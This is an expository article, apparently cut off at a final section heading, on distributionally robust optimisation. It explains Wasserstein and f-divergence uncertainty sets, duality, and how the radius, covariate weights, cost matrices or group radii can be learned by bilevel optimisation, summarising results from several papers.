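# Learning the uncertainty set in distributionally robust training by bilevel optimisation

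## Worst-case training and the uncertainty set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to stay accurate when later data differ from the training data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, whereas DRO minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a set of distributions around the training data. This set is called the uncertainty set, or in many papers the ambiguity set. Researchers use DRO to guard against small samples, deliberately corrupted inputs, and differences between where the data came from and where people use the model.

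The results of DRO depend heavily on the uncertainty set. With a very small set, DRO is nearly the same as ordinary training. With a very large one, the model loses accuracy in exchange for protection against distributions that will never occur. Most papers fix the set before training. Some methods instead learn it together with the model by nesting one optimisation problem inside another, and they build on the standard techniques described next.

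### From the average loss to the worst case

Write $z = (x, y)$ for one example with inputs $x$ and outcome $y$, $\theta$ for the model's parameters, and $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss on that example. Training on $n$ examples usually means solving

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

This average is an expectation under the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each training example. Minimising it makes sense if $\hat P_n$ resembles the distribution the model will face. The two distributions can differ for two different reasons.

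The sample may be too small. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) describe the resulting bias, known as the optimizer's curse, in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Minimisation tends to select a $\theta$ whose loss on the sample is low partly by chance. Its training loss is therefore on average lower than the best loss attainable under the true distribution, while its true loss is never lower than that best value. The true distribution may also have changed, as when a hospital adopts a model that another hospital trained on its own patients. More records from the first hospital would reduce the sampling error but would not correct for the change.

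DRO replaces the single distribution $\hat P_n$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ and solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal U} \; \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

The supremum is the largest expected loss that any distribution in the set can produce. A common picture is a game in which a learner picks $\theta$, and then a fictitious adversary picks the distribution $Q$ that gives this $\theta$ the largest expected loss. If the set contains the distribution on which the model is later used, the expected loss there cannot exceed the worst-case value from training. The set's coverage is the probability that it contains the true distribution.

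### The Wasserstein ball

To say which distributions lie "around" the training data, one needs a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance starts from a transport cost $c(z, z')$, the price of moving one unit of probability from position $z$ to position $z'$. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much probability goes from where to where, and the distance is the price of the cheapest plan that turns one distribution into the other:

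$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb E_{(Z,Z') \sim \pi}[c(Z, Z')],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the joint distributions whose two marginals are $P$ and $Q$. Kuhn and colleagues give the usual picture of reshaping one pile of dirt into another.

In a small example, the training distribution $\hat P_n$ puts probability one half on each of the points 0 and 1, and a second distribution puts one half on each of 0 and 3. The Wasserstein distance between them is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The best plan leaves the half at 0 in place and moves the other half from 1 to 3, which gives a distance of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. (Moving the half at 0 to 3 and the half at 1 to 0 would give 2.) The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ is the set of all distributions within distance $\rho$ of $\hat P_n$, so the second distribution lies on the boundary of the ball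 of radius 1.

The cost can vary by direction. For supervised learning, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the common choice of setting the cost of changing the outcome $y$ to infinity, so that the adversary can alter only the inputs. An infinite cost can also confine the adversary to a small region of an image. A less drastic option is to give each input variable a weight $w_j$ in the cost, where a high weight raises the cost of perturbing that variable. The cost thus determines how far the ball reaches in each direction, within the overall reach set by the radius.

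The transport cost also has to grow fast enough with distance to keep the worst-case loss finite. Wu, Li and Mao (2022) note in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that when the cost is plain distance, the worst case can be infinite for a loss that is not Lipschitz continuous, meaning its slope has no upper bound, as with squared error. The adversary can move a tiny amount of probability very far away, where the loss grows faster than the transport cost.

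### Other common sets

The distributions in an f-divergence ball use only the training points and differ only in the probabilities they assign to them. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the divergence is $D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb E_P[f(dQ/dP)]$, and $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A distribution that puts any probability where the training data have none has infinite divergence, so no such ball contains the distribution in the example above that puts probability one half at 3. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, suspect that this restriction encourages overfitting.

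A simpler uncertainty set is available when the data are divided into labelled environments, each collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one decade. If $P_e$ is the distribution in environment $e$, the set can consist of all mixtures of the $P_e$. The expected loss is linear in the mixing proportions, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst single environment, and the learner minimises the largest of the environment losses. This set is easy to justify because it is built entirely from observed data, but for the same reason it offers no protection against conditions outside the range of the recorded ones.

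*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) lists several further families of uncertainty sets, including sets that constrain the distribution's moments. It also studies a hybrid in which the adversary both moves and reweights the examples.

### Duality and the penalty form

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, including continuous ones. Even evaluating the distance can be hopeless: Kuhn and colleagues recall that the problem is #P-hard, a class believed to lie beyond efficient computation, already when one distribution is uniform on a cube and the other has two points. What makes the worst case manageable is a duality result. For continuous losses and costs,

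$$\sup_{Q:\, W_c(Q, \hat P_n) \le \rho} \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\lambda(\theta; z_i) \Big\}, \qquad \phi_\lambda(\theta; z_i) = \sup_{z} \{\ell(\theta; z) - \lambda\, c(z, z_i)\}.$$

The formula lets the adversary exceed the budget $\rho$ but penalises each unit of transport cost by the multiplier $\lambda$. Because the training examples no longer share a fixed budget, the adversary can find the best perturbation of each one separately. The search over distributions becomes $n$ separate searches over single data points plus a search over the number $\lambda$.

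An example from Kuhn and colleagues can be checked by hand. There is one training point, at 0, and data cannot exceed 2. The loss is $\max\{0, z - 1\}$, the transport cost is distance, and $\rho = 0.5$. Moving the whole point to 0.5 leaves the loss at zero. The adversary does better by moving a quarter of the probability to 2, which has a transport cost of $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ and gives an expected loss of 0.25. In the dual, the per-example supremum is $\max\{0, 1 - 2\lambda\}$, so the objective to minimise is $0.5\lambda + \max\{0, 1 - 2\lambda\}$. Its minimum is 0.25, at $\lambda = 0.5$, which matches the adversary's expected loss.

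For neural networks, Sinha and colleagues take a shortcut. They give up on prescribing $\rho$, fix $\lambda$ in advance, and minimise the average of $\phi_\lambda(\theta; z_i)$. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a training example $z_i$.
2. Starting from $z_i$, run gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta; z) - \lambda\, c(z, z_i)$ over the data point $z$, to get an approximately worst version $\hat z$.
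3. Update $\theta$ with an ordinary gradient step on the loss at $\hat z$.

The third step is valid because, at the exact maximiser, the gradient of $\phi_\lambda$ with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the loss there, so there is no need to differentiate through the ascent. The second step is reliable only when the gradient of the loss with respect to the data has Lipschitz constant $L$, the cost is 1-strongly convex and $\lambda$ exceeds $L$. The function in step 2 is then strongly concave, and ascent finds its single peak quickly. Under these assumptions, Sinha and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, the same as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. In their implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

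A large $\lambda$ means a small ball, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate amounts of robustness. The guarantee also excludes networks with ReLU activations, whose kinks make the exact search NP-hard. The radius is now computed after training, as the average transport cost of the perturbations that the ascent found. In the one-point example, the adversary moves nothing when $\lambda$ is above 0.5 and moves everything to 2 when $\lambda$ is below 0.5. The implied radius therefore jumps from 0 to 2, and no value of $\lambda$ singles out the radius 0.5. Strong concavity rules out such jumps, which is another reason for the condition on $\lambda$. The choice between adjusting $\lambda$ and adjusting the radius therefore matters for a method that learns the size of the set.

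### The ball as a penalty on coefficients

For linear regression the worst case has a closed form. Let the loss be the absolute error $|y - \theta^\top x|$ and let the cost be a norm $\|\cdot\|$ of the displacement. If the adversary moves an example by $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$, the error changes by at most $\|(-\theta, 1)\|_* \cdot \|(\Delta x, \Delta y)\|$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, defined as the largest inner product with any vector of norm at most one. The average displacement may not exceed $\rho$, so the average loss can rise by at most $\rho\,\|(-\theta, 1)\|_*$. If nothing restricts where the data may lie, the adversary can achieve exactly that rise by pushing points straight away from the regression plane. Chen and Paschalidis (2017), in *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, arrive in this way at the problem

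$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |y_i - \theta^\top x_i| + \rho\,\|(-\theta, 1)\|_*.$$

If the transport cost of moving $y$ is infinite, the penalty becomes the norm regulariser $\rho\,\|\theta\|_*$. When the norm measures the largest absolute change in any single input, its dual is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the lasso penalty. Blanchet and colleagues cite the corresponding equivalence for logistic regression, where the regularisation strength is also the radius of a ball. Tuning such a penalty is therefore, in effect, choosing the size of an uncertainty set.

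The transport weights also appear in the penalty, in inverted form. For a weighted Euclidean norm with one weight $w_j$ per input and an outcome the adversary cannot change, Chen and Paschalidis's formula reduces to the penalty $\rho\sqrt{\sum_j \theta_j^2 / w_j}$. A larger $w_j$ makes input $j$ harder to perturb and reduces the penalty on its coefficient, so choosing the weights amounts to deciding which variables the model may rely on.

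The correspondence is looser outside linear models. When the cost is a norm, Kuhn and colleagues show that the average loss plus $\rho$ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the data is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) proves that, for a broad class of smooth losses, the problem is asymptotically equivalent to penalising the size of the loss gradient with respect to the data.

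### Over-pessimism

In the penalty view, a large enough radius makes the best worst-case model ignore its inputs. As the coefficients grow from $\theta = 0$, the average loss falls at most at some finite rate per unit of $\|\theta\|_*$, and because the loss is convex, it never falls faster further out. Once $\rho$ exceeds that rate, increasing the coefficients raises the penalty by more than it lowers the average loss, so the worst-case loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$.

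Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, give the exact threshold for squared loss with an immovable outcome. They measure the radius with a distance of order $p \ge 2$, which averages the $p$-th powers of the displacements and then takes the $p$-th root. The all-zero model is optimal if and only if

$$\rho \;\ge\; \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{n^{1/p}\,\|y\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

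where $X$ is the matrix of inputs and $y$ the vector of outcomes. The case $p = 2$ makes this concrete. If the inputs have mean zero and unit variance, the outcomes have mean zero, and the norm is the largest change in any input, the right-hand side is simply the largest absolute correlation between an input and the outcome. Suppose the best predictor in a medical dataset correlates with the outcome at 0.3. A ball that allows typical displacements of 0.3 standard deviations then wipes out the whole model, which does not sound like an extreme amount of shift.

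The ball lets the adversary shift all inputs of all patients at once, each in the direction that most increases the loss. When a hospital buys a new scanner or its patient population ages, some variables shift much more than others. A ball wide enough to include the real change in the unstable variables also includes equally large changes in the stable ones, so training discards information that would have stayed reliable. This drop in accuracy or confidence from guarding against implausible distributions is called over-pessimism.

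Stefansson and colleagues also show that when there are more inputs than examples and the examples are linearly independent, every radius below a second threshold gives the same model, the smallest one that fits the training data perfectly. In that setting, the radius affects the fit only between the two thresholds.

Hu, Niu and colleagues proved a related result about f-divergence balls in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018). They showed that in classification, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over such a set also has the lowest error on the training distribution, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. Suppose the adversary may at most double the weight of any example. A classifier with 10% error then has a worst-case error of 20%, and one with 12%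 error has a worst-case error of 24%, so their ranking doesn't change.

In practice one trains on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, for which the finding is a little weaker. Any stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. Hu and colleagues blame the mismatch between the training and test losses, and also a set that is too flexible because it allows any reweighting of individual examples. They therefore built assumptions about the structure of the shift into the set. The theorems cover only f-divergence balls, not Wasserstein balls, where the adversary moves points instead of reweighting them. The steeper-loss result also holds for regression when training and testing use the same loss. In that case the steeper loss may make the model robust to a shift, but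 it can also make training extremely sensitive to outliers. For classification, the theorems are good evidence that adjusting the radius alone cannot correct for a set of the wrong shape.

### Three layers, and why the set usually stays fixed

If the set is to be learned, it becomes a variable. Let $s$ stand for its parameters, for example the radius $\rho$, the covariate weights $w$, or both. The problem is then

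$$\min_s \; R(\theta^*(s)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(s) \in \arg\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal U(s)} \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be a solution to another optimisation problem. The outer problem is to choose the set that gives the best value of an objective $R$, evaluated on the trained model. The inner problem is to train the model against the worst case in that set. Since the inner problem is already a min-max problem, there are three nested layers, with the adversary innermost, the model in the middle and the set on top. Blanchet and colleagues, like many others, use "outer" and "inner" only for the lower two layers, calling the learner the outer player and the adversary the inner one.

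A min-max problem is also nested, but one level minimises the same objective that the other maximises. In a bilevel problem, the outer objective $R$ can differ from the inner loss. It must differ when we learn the uncertainty set, because the worst-case loss is always lowest for the smallest set.

Most work avoids the third layer by fixing the set through theory or cross-validation. The theoretical route picks the smallest radius that achieves a stated confidence. If the set must cover the true distribution, a small radius can require a lot of data. By the rates that Kuhn and colleagues quote, the distance between $\hat P_n$ and the truth shrinks like $n^{-1/m}$ for data in $m$ dimensions, so with ten variables, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) obtains sets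 that shrink faster by exploiting independence between groups of variables.

Other authors set weaker requirements for the radius. Blanchet and colleagues describe a rule that only requires the true regression coefficients to be optimal for some distribution in the ball with, say, 95% confidence. The radius, measured in squared distance, then falls like $1/n$. Stefansson and colleagues get an error guarantee with a radius proportional to $\sqrt{\log d / n}$ for $d$ inputs, without knowing the noise level. Cross-validation chooses the radius without theory, by testing a grid of values on held-out data. In the experiments that Blanchet and colleagues cite, it performed about as well as the confidence rule.

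This is very convenient for a single radius, but it stops working when the set has many parameters. Ten candidate values for each of twenty covariate weights make $10^{20}$ combinations, and each one requires a full round of robust training. The alternative is to follow the hypergradient, the derivative of $R$ with respect to $s$ through the trained model, which is harder to compute than an ordinary gradient. So the transport cost has mostly stayed at a default; Blanchet and colleagues wrote that earlier work had taken it as given.

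A more basic limitation of the confidence rules above is that their radii go to zero as data accumulate, because they protect against sampling error. Birrell and Shen likewise distinguish radii that shrink as the sample grows, which suit regularisation, from fixed radii, which suit adversarial training. If a model has to move between hospitals, the radius should stay above zero however much data the first hospital provides. Cross-validation on randomly held-out records does not help either, since those records come from the same hospital as the training data. Information about which variables shift, and how far, has to come from data gathered under different conditions. Stable Adversarial Learning uses such data, learning covariate weights from several training environments.

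## Choosing which part of the set to learn

A learned uncertainty set can have one parameter or thousands. More parameters let the set match the real shift more closely, so training loses less accuracy by protecting against implausible distributions, but the data have to determine every parameter.

### One radius

The simplest option is to keep the transport cost $c$ at a default and tune only the radius $\rho$ of the ball $\{Q : W_c(Q,\hat P_n) \le \rho\}$. The radius limits how far the data may move, but can't specify that some variables move more than others. Held-out records from the same source are enough to tune the radius against sampling error, but not against distribution shift.

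A hypergradient is hard to justify for learning a single number such as the radius $\rho$. Cross-validation over ten radii needs ten training runs per fold, and they can all run in parallel. It also shows how the held-out loss changes with $\rho$, and so whether the radius matters.

Robust Wasserstein profile inference avoids even these runs. This is the confidence rule that asks only for the true parameters to be optimal under some distribution in the ball. It rests on the profile function

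$$r_n(\theta) = \inf_Q \{ W_c(Q,\hat P_n) : \mathbb E_Q[\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;Z)] = 0 \},$$

which is the smallest transport cost that turns the training data into a distribution for which $\theta$ is optimal. (For a convex loss, a zero expected gradient means optimality.) The rule sets $\rho$ to the 95% quantile of $r_n(\theta^\star)$, where $\theta^\star$ stands for the true parameters.

For example, suppose we estimate a mean with loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$ and use squared distance as the transport cost. Then $\theta$ is optimal for $Q$ exactly when $Q$ has mean $\theta$. The minimum cost of changing the mean by $\Delta$ is $\Delta^2$, achieved by moving every point by $\Delta$, so $r_n(\theta^\star)$ is the squared error of the sample mean. With variance 1 and 100 examples, its 95% quantile is about 0.0384. A ball of that radius allows the whole sample to shift by up to $\sqrt{0.0384}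 \approx 0.196$, which is the half-width of the usual 95% confidence interval for a mean.

For general models, Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a procedure that needs only an initial estimate of the parameters:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, and how that gradient changes when the inputs move.
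2. Draw many normal random vectors with the same covariance as these gradients. Each draw simulates the sampling error of the average gradient.
3. For each draw, find the cheapest displacement of the examples that changes the average gradient by that amount. To first order this is a quadratic problem.
4. Take the 95% quantile of the resulting costs and divide it by $n$.

The procedure uses no validation data and also yields a confidence region for the coefficients. But it needs a transport cost to start from, and it still covers only sampling error.

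### One weight per covariate

The next option gives each of the $d$ inputs its own price:

$$c_w(x,x') = \sum_{j=1}^d w_j\,(x_j-x'_j)^2 .$$

Such a set can represent shifts in which some variables move much further than others. Suppose the inputs are age and image brightness, both measured in standard deviations, with weights 9 and 1 and $\rho = 0.09$. The adversary can then shift the whole sample by 0.1 in age or by 0.3 in brightness.

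Choosing the weights requires data from at least two environments, as in Stable Adversarial Learning. Chaouach and colleagues take a coarser approach, splitting the inputs into independent blocks, but the analyst has to supply the split.

### Why the scale needs fixing

The radius and the weights both control the size of the set. Multiplying every weight by a constant $k$ multiplies the cost of every transport plan, and therefore every distance, by $k$. The ball of radius $\rho$ under the new weights then contains exactly the same distributions as the ball of radius $\rho/k$ under the old ones. In the example above, weights of 18 and 2 with $\rho = 0.18$ describe the same set as weights of 9 and 1 with $\rho = 0.09$.

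Some methods put the weights inside the square, so the cost is $\sum_j (w_j(x_j - x'_j))^2$. Multiplying every weight by $k$ then has the same effect as dividing the radius $\rho$ by $k^2$. Radii from different methods cannot be compared without checking which convention each one uses.

The penalty form has the same redundancy, since the weights and the multiplier enter only through the product $\lambda\,c_w$. Scaling $c_w$ up and $\lambda$ down by the same factor changes neither the model nor the outer objective, so an algorithm that updates both has no basis for dividing a change between them, and the two can drift together. The algorithm therefore has to either fix $\rho$ and let the weights determine the size of the set, or fix the scale of the weights, for instance by setting the smallest to 1, and learn $\rho$ separately. Either way, $d$ free parameters remain.

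Even with $\rho$ fixed, an algorithm can shrink the set by raising all the weights at once. Holding the smallest weight at 1 preserves the full range of the variable with that weight. Profile inference avoids the shrinkage because its radius is a quantile of transport costs. Multiplying all the weights by $k$ also multiplies the radius by $k$, so the set stays the same.

### A full matrix

Separate weights miss shifts in which variables move together. The Mahalanobis cost covers these with a symmetric, positive semi-definite matrix $M$:

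$$c_M(x,x') = (x-x')^\top M\,(x-x').$$

The matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, or 210 for twenty covariates, and the radius again adds no free parameter once the matrix's scale is free. For linear regression with squared loss, Blanchet and colleagues prove that the square root of the worst-case loss is the root mean squared error plus $\sqrt\rho\,\sqrt{\theta^\top M^{-1}\theta}$.

Suppose one machine produces two blood readings, and recalibrating it moves both by the same amount. A matrix $M$ can weight squared distance by 1 for joint movement and by 100 for movement in opposite directions. The penalty term $\sqrt{\theta^\top M^{-1}\theta}$ is then 1.41 for the coefficients $(1,1)$, but only 0.14 for $(1,-1)$. The model can therefore rely on the difference between the readings, which recalibration doesn't change, with little penalty. With a separate weight for each reading, the penalty doesn't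 depend on the signs of the coefficients, so it is the same for both models.

Estimating such a matrix takes a lot of data. The differences in average inputs between three hospitals span at most two directions, so they provide no information about most of the matrix's 210 entries. A method that learns a full matrix from a few environments needs strong regularisation or outside information.

### Learning the matrix before the model

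Blanchet and colleagues take their matrix from metric learning, a family of methods that fit a distance to examples of similar and dissimilar pairs. The first step forms two lists of training pairs. $\mathcal S$ holds pairs of near neighbours with the same label, and $\mathcal D$ holds pairs with different labels. The second step solves

$$\min_{M \succeq 0} \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal S} c_M(x_i,x_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal D} c_M(x_i,x_j) \ge 1 .$$

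The solution charges a high price for directions that separate the classes and a low price for the others. With $M$ fixed, the third step trains the robust model and picks the radius by 5-fold cross-validation. No gradient has to pass through the trained model. (Taken literally, the second step is linear in $M$ and has a solution that prices a single direction and leaves all others free. The penalty formula needs a positive definite matrix, so in practice one would add a regularisation term.)

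They tested this on six small classification problems from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, with 20 to 150 training examples and 200 random splits each. The learned cost gave a lower average test loss than logistic regression with a lasso penalty on all six. Accuracy was higher on four, by 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and lower on the other two, by 1.1 and 0.3 points. A variant that measures distances after a quadratic transformation of the inputs did about as well or slightly better.

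The lasso was a weak baseline on the dataset with the largest gain. It reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for logistic regression without a penalty and 73.3% for the learned cost. The lasso penalty also corresponds to a differently shaped ball from the learned cost. The comparison didn't include a robust model with an ordinary Euclidean cost, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the matrix and how much from changing the norm.

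More important for shift, the training and test examples came from the same source. The results are therefore evidence about small samples, but little evidence about how a model would perform elsewhere. The method could even do harm when a model is moved. Suppose one hospital stamps a mark on the scans of its sickest patients. The mark separates the classes very well, so metric learning allows only small changes to it within the uncertainty set. The robust model may then rely on the mark, which means nothing at the next hospital.

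In *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) warn that a matrix learned this way can make the test error more variable. To address this, they allow for errors in the similarity statements, each of which specifies that example $i$ should lie closer to $j$ than to $k$. They assume that only, say, 90% of the statements are right, and fit the matrix to whichever 90% it currently satisfies worst.

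### A mixture of given costs

Outside knowledge can cut down the number of parameters. Suppose a hospital already has models that others trained on related populations, with coefficient vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$. Wang, Si and Liu use the cost

$$c_a(x,x') = \|x-x'\|^2 + \sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\big(v_j^\top(x-x')\big)^2, \qquad a_j \ge 0,$$

which adds a surcharge for any perturbation that changes an earlier model's prediction. Only the $m$ multipliers $a_j$ and the radius are free. The first term always has coefficient 1, which settles the scale.

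With a Euclidean norm and a single direction of unit length, the surcharge divides the squared penalty on the coefficient along $v$ by $1+a$. At $a = 0$ the earlier model has no influence. At $a = \infty$ the adversary may not change its predictions at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that linear regression with infinite multipliers is equivalent to

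$$\min_{\theta,\;\vartheta\in\operatorname{span}(v_1,\dots,v_m)} \sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i (y_i-\theta^\top x_i)^2} \;+\; \sqrt\rho\,\|\theta-\vartheta\|_* .$$

A very large radius here drives the coefficients towards the best-fitting combination of the earlier models, which is far less pessimistic than driving them to zero, as an ordinary ball does. A useless earlier model does limited damage, because the fit can give it a weight of zero in $\vartheta$. But the number of earlier models has to stay small. If their coefficient vectors span all $d$ dimensions and every multiplier is infinite, the adversary cannot move anything, and the problem reduces to ordinary training.

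This set can include shifts that leave the earlier models' predictions roughly unchanged. Wang, Si and Liu prove that their confidence regions are more likely than standard ones to cover the coefficients of future populations if those coefficients vary mainly outside the given directions. If the populations differ along the given directions instead, the extra penalty removes protection where the model needs it. They choose the multipliers by cross-validation over a small grid and use profile inference to set the radius for each candidate. Profile inference selects a larger radius when an earlier model matches the current population more closely, and the larger radius pulls the new model closer to the earlier one.

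### One radius per group

When the data come with group labels, each group can have its own ball:

$$\mathcal U = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^G q_g Q_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g = 1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g) \le \rho_g \Big\}.$$

Here $P_g$ is the training distribution of group $g$. A bound on $W_\infty$ limits how far any piece of probability can move, whereas a bound on the usual Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement. The weights $q_g$ allow for changes in the proportions of the groups, and the $G$ radii allow for changes within each group. Learning the radii requires group labels and validation examples from every group.

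*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo et al., 2025) replaces the separate radii with a rule, $\rho_g = \varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the size of the group, and tunes only $\varepsilon$. A group of 100 examples gets ten times the radius of a group of 10,000. The rule makes sense for sampling error, but it cannot give a large radius to a large group whose distribution is about to change.

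Two methods learn the sizes. *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) addresses the case in which a person's group is unknown at prediction time. It uses an f-divergence ball for the group weights and a Wasserstein ball inside each group. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the adversary's distributions, and a derivative-free search adjusts the sizes of the balls. The search fits a quick-to-compute approximation to the results of the sizes tried so far and uses it to pick the next sizes to try. This avoids computing the hypergradient, but the number of trials needed tends to grow quickly with the number of groups.

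In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) use gradients to learn the radii. The adversary perturbs the network's internal representation of each example, just before the final linear layer. The inner problem trains that layer on the training data. The outer problem minimises the largest group loss on validation data by adjusting the radii, the rest of the network, and a penalty that keeps the group weights from becoming too uneven.

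In each of their three datasets, both the mix of groups and the rarest group itself change between training and testing. In the coloured handwritten digits, one group is rotated by 90 degrees in validation and testing. In the celebrity photographs, the blond men wear glasses only in the test set. In the online comments, the toxic ones that mention Black people also mention white people in the test set, but never in training. The worst-group accuracies, in percent over three runs, were as follows.

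| Choice of radius | Digits | Photographs | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 73.9 ± 0.9 | 77.0 ± 4.3 | 57.9 ± 5.1 |
| One radius, grid search | 72.3 ± 2.1 | 82.5 ± 2.0 | 54.7 ± 2.3 |
| One radius, learned | 74.0 ± 0.3 | 81.8 ± 3.5 | 59.5 ± 3.5 |
| One radius per group, learned | 74.2 ± 0.3 | 82.8 ± 3.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 |

A nonzero radius clearly seems to help on the photographs. Learning a separate radius for each group adds 0.2 and 1.0 points over a single learned radius on two datasets and loses 2.1 on the third, differences that could easily be noise. Shen and colleagues also ran the method of Jo and colleagues, which reached 72.4% on the photographs and 40.8% on the comments. The bilevel method beats both figures even with the radius at zero. All of its advantage over that method on the comments, and a little under half on the photographs, therefore comes from the other things the outer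 problem adjusts, probably mainly from fitting the network to validation data.

Extra radii also loosen the error bound that Shen and colleagues derive. The bound contains a term that grows like $\sqrt{k/n_{\min}}$, where $k$ is the number of tuned quantities and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest validation group. With four groups, $k$ is 3 for a single radius and 6 for separate radii, so keeping the term at the same level with separate radii requires about twice as many validation examples from the rarest group.

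The scale problem also appears here in another form. If the network doubles its internal representation and the final layer halves its coefficients, the predictions stay the same, but each radius now covers shifts only half as large relative to the representation. The penalties on the size of the network's parameters limit this rescaling, but the learned radii of two different networks are still not comparable.

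### A radius predicted from context

The amount of shift can vary with circumstances observable in advance, such as recent market volatility. The radius then becomes a function $\rho_\psi(u)$ of a context $u$ that describes those circumstances. A simple form is $\rho_\psi(u) = \exp(\psi_0 + \psi^\top u)$, which has one more parameter than there are context variables. A neural network used instead can have thousands of parameters, as in the portfolio method of Guo (2026), *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

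An uncertainty set that depends on context can be wide in turbulent periods and narrow in calm ones. Learning such a set requires a long record with many different contexts. With only three hospitals, for example, a function that predicts the set's radius from hospital characteristics would have only three points to fit.

### Relations between groups

With many environments, the way they relate to each other carries information too. The worst environment may be an oddity that resembles nothing the model will meet later. Qiao and Peng (2023), in *Topology-Aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore keep the set of mixtures of training groups but hold the mixing weights near a prior $p$:

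$$\mathcal U = \Big\{ \sum_{e=1}^m q_e P_e \;:\; q_e \ge 0,\ \sum_e q_e = 1,\ \|q-p\|_2 \le \tau \Big\}.$$

The prior comes from a graph with one node per group. The graph has $m(m-1)/2$ possible connections between $m$ groups, but it influences training only through the $m$ entries of $p$. Building it from data takes four steps:

1. Train a model the ordinary way and use its features to measure the similarity of every pair of examples.
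2. Simulate a random walk between similar examples, and record how the probability of each group spreads after different numbers of steps.
3. Add up the differences in spread between each pair of groups. The total approximates a Wasserstein distance and serves as the distance between them in the graph.
4. Compute the centrality of each group, meaning the share of shortest paths between other groups that run through it, and turn these values into prior weights.

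Robust training then starts with $p$ fixed and a penalty in place of the limit $\tau$. Qiao and Peng leave joint learning of the graph and the model to future work, although gradients could pass through their construction. If the groups have known positions, such as neighbouring states on a map, a second version takes the graph from the map. It counts the paths from training groups to test groups, so it uses knowledge of where people will apply the model.

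On two synthetic classification tasks, accuracy rose from 58.0% with ordinary training to 67.9% for the task with 15 groups, and from 76.0% to 90.7% for the one with 60. The regression task was to predict six months of temperatures in American states from the previous six months. With 24 northern states for training and 24 southern ones for testing, the mean squared error was 1.426 with ordinary training, 1.356 with training on the worst group, 1.177 with the graph from the map, and 1.129 with the graph from data. On satellite images of floods, with one of 11 flood events held out, the overlap between predicted and actual flooding rose only from 0.433 with worst-group training to 0.450.

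In an ablation on the temperature task, weighting the groups by the prior alone, with no adversary, gave an error of 1.829, much worse than ordinary training. The prior therefore seems to help by restraining the adversary, not simply because central groups are better training data. In the smaller synthetic task, ordinary worst-group training put the most weight on the group furthest from the test groups, while using the graph moved the weight to groups nearer the test groups.

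The set still contains only mixtures of recorded groups, and Qiao and Peng's guarantee is tight only if the test distribution is close to such a mixture. Southern temperatures probably lie partly outside any mixture of northern ones, so the guarantee doesn't explain that result very well.

### When to learn the set jointly

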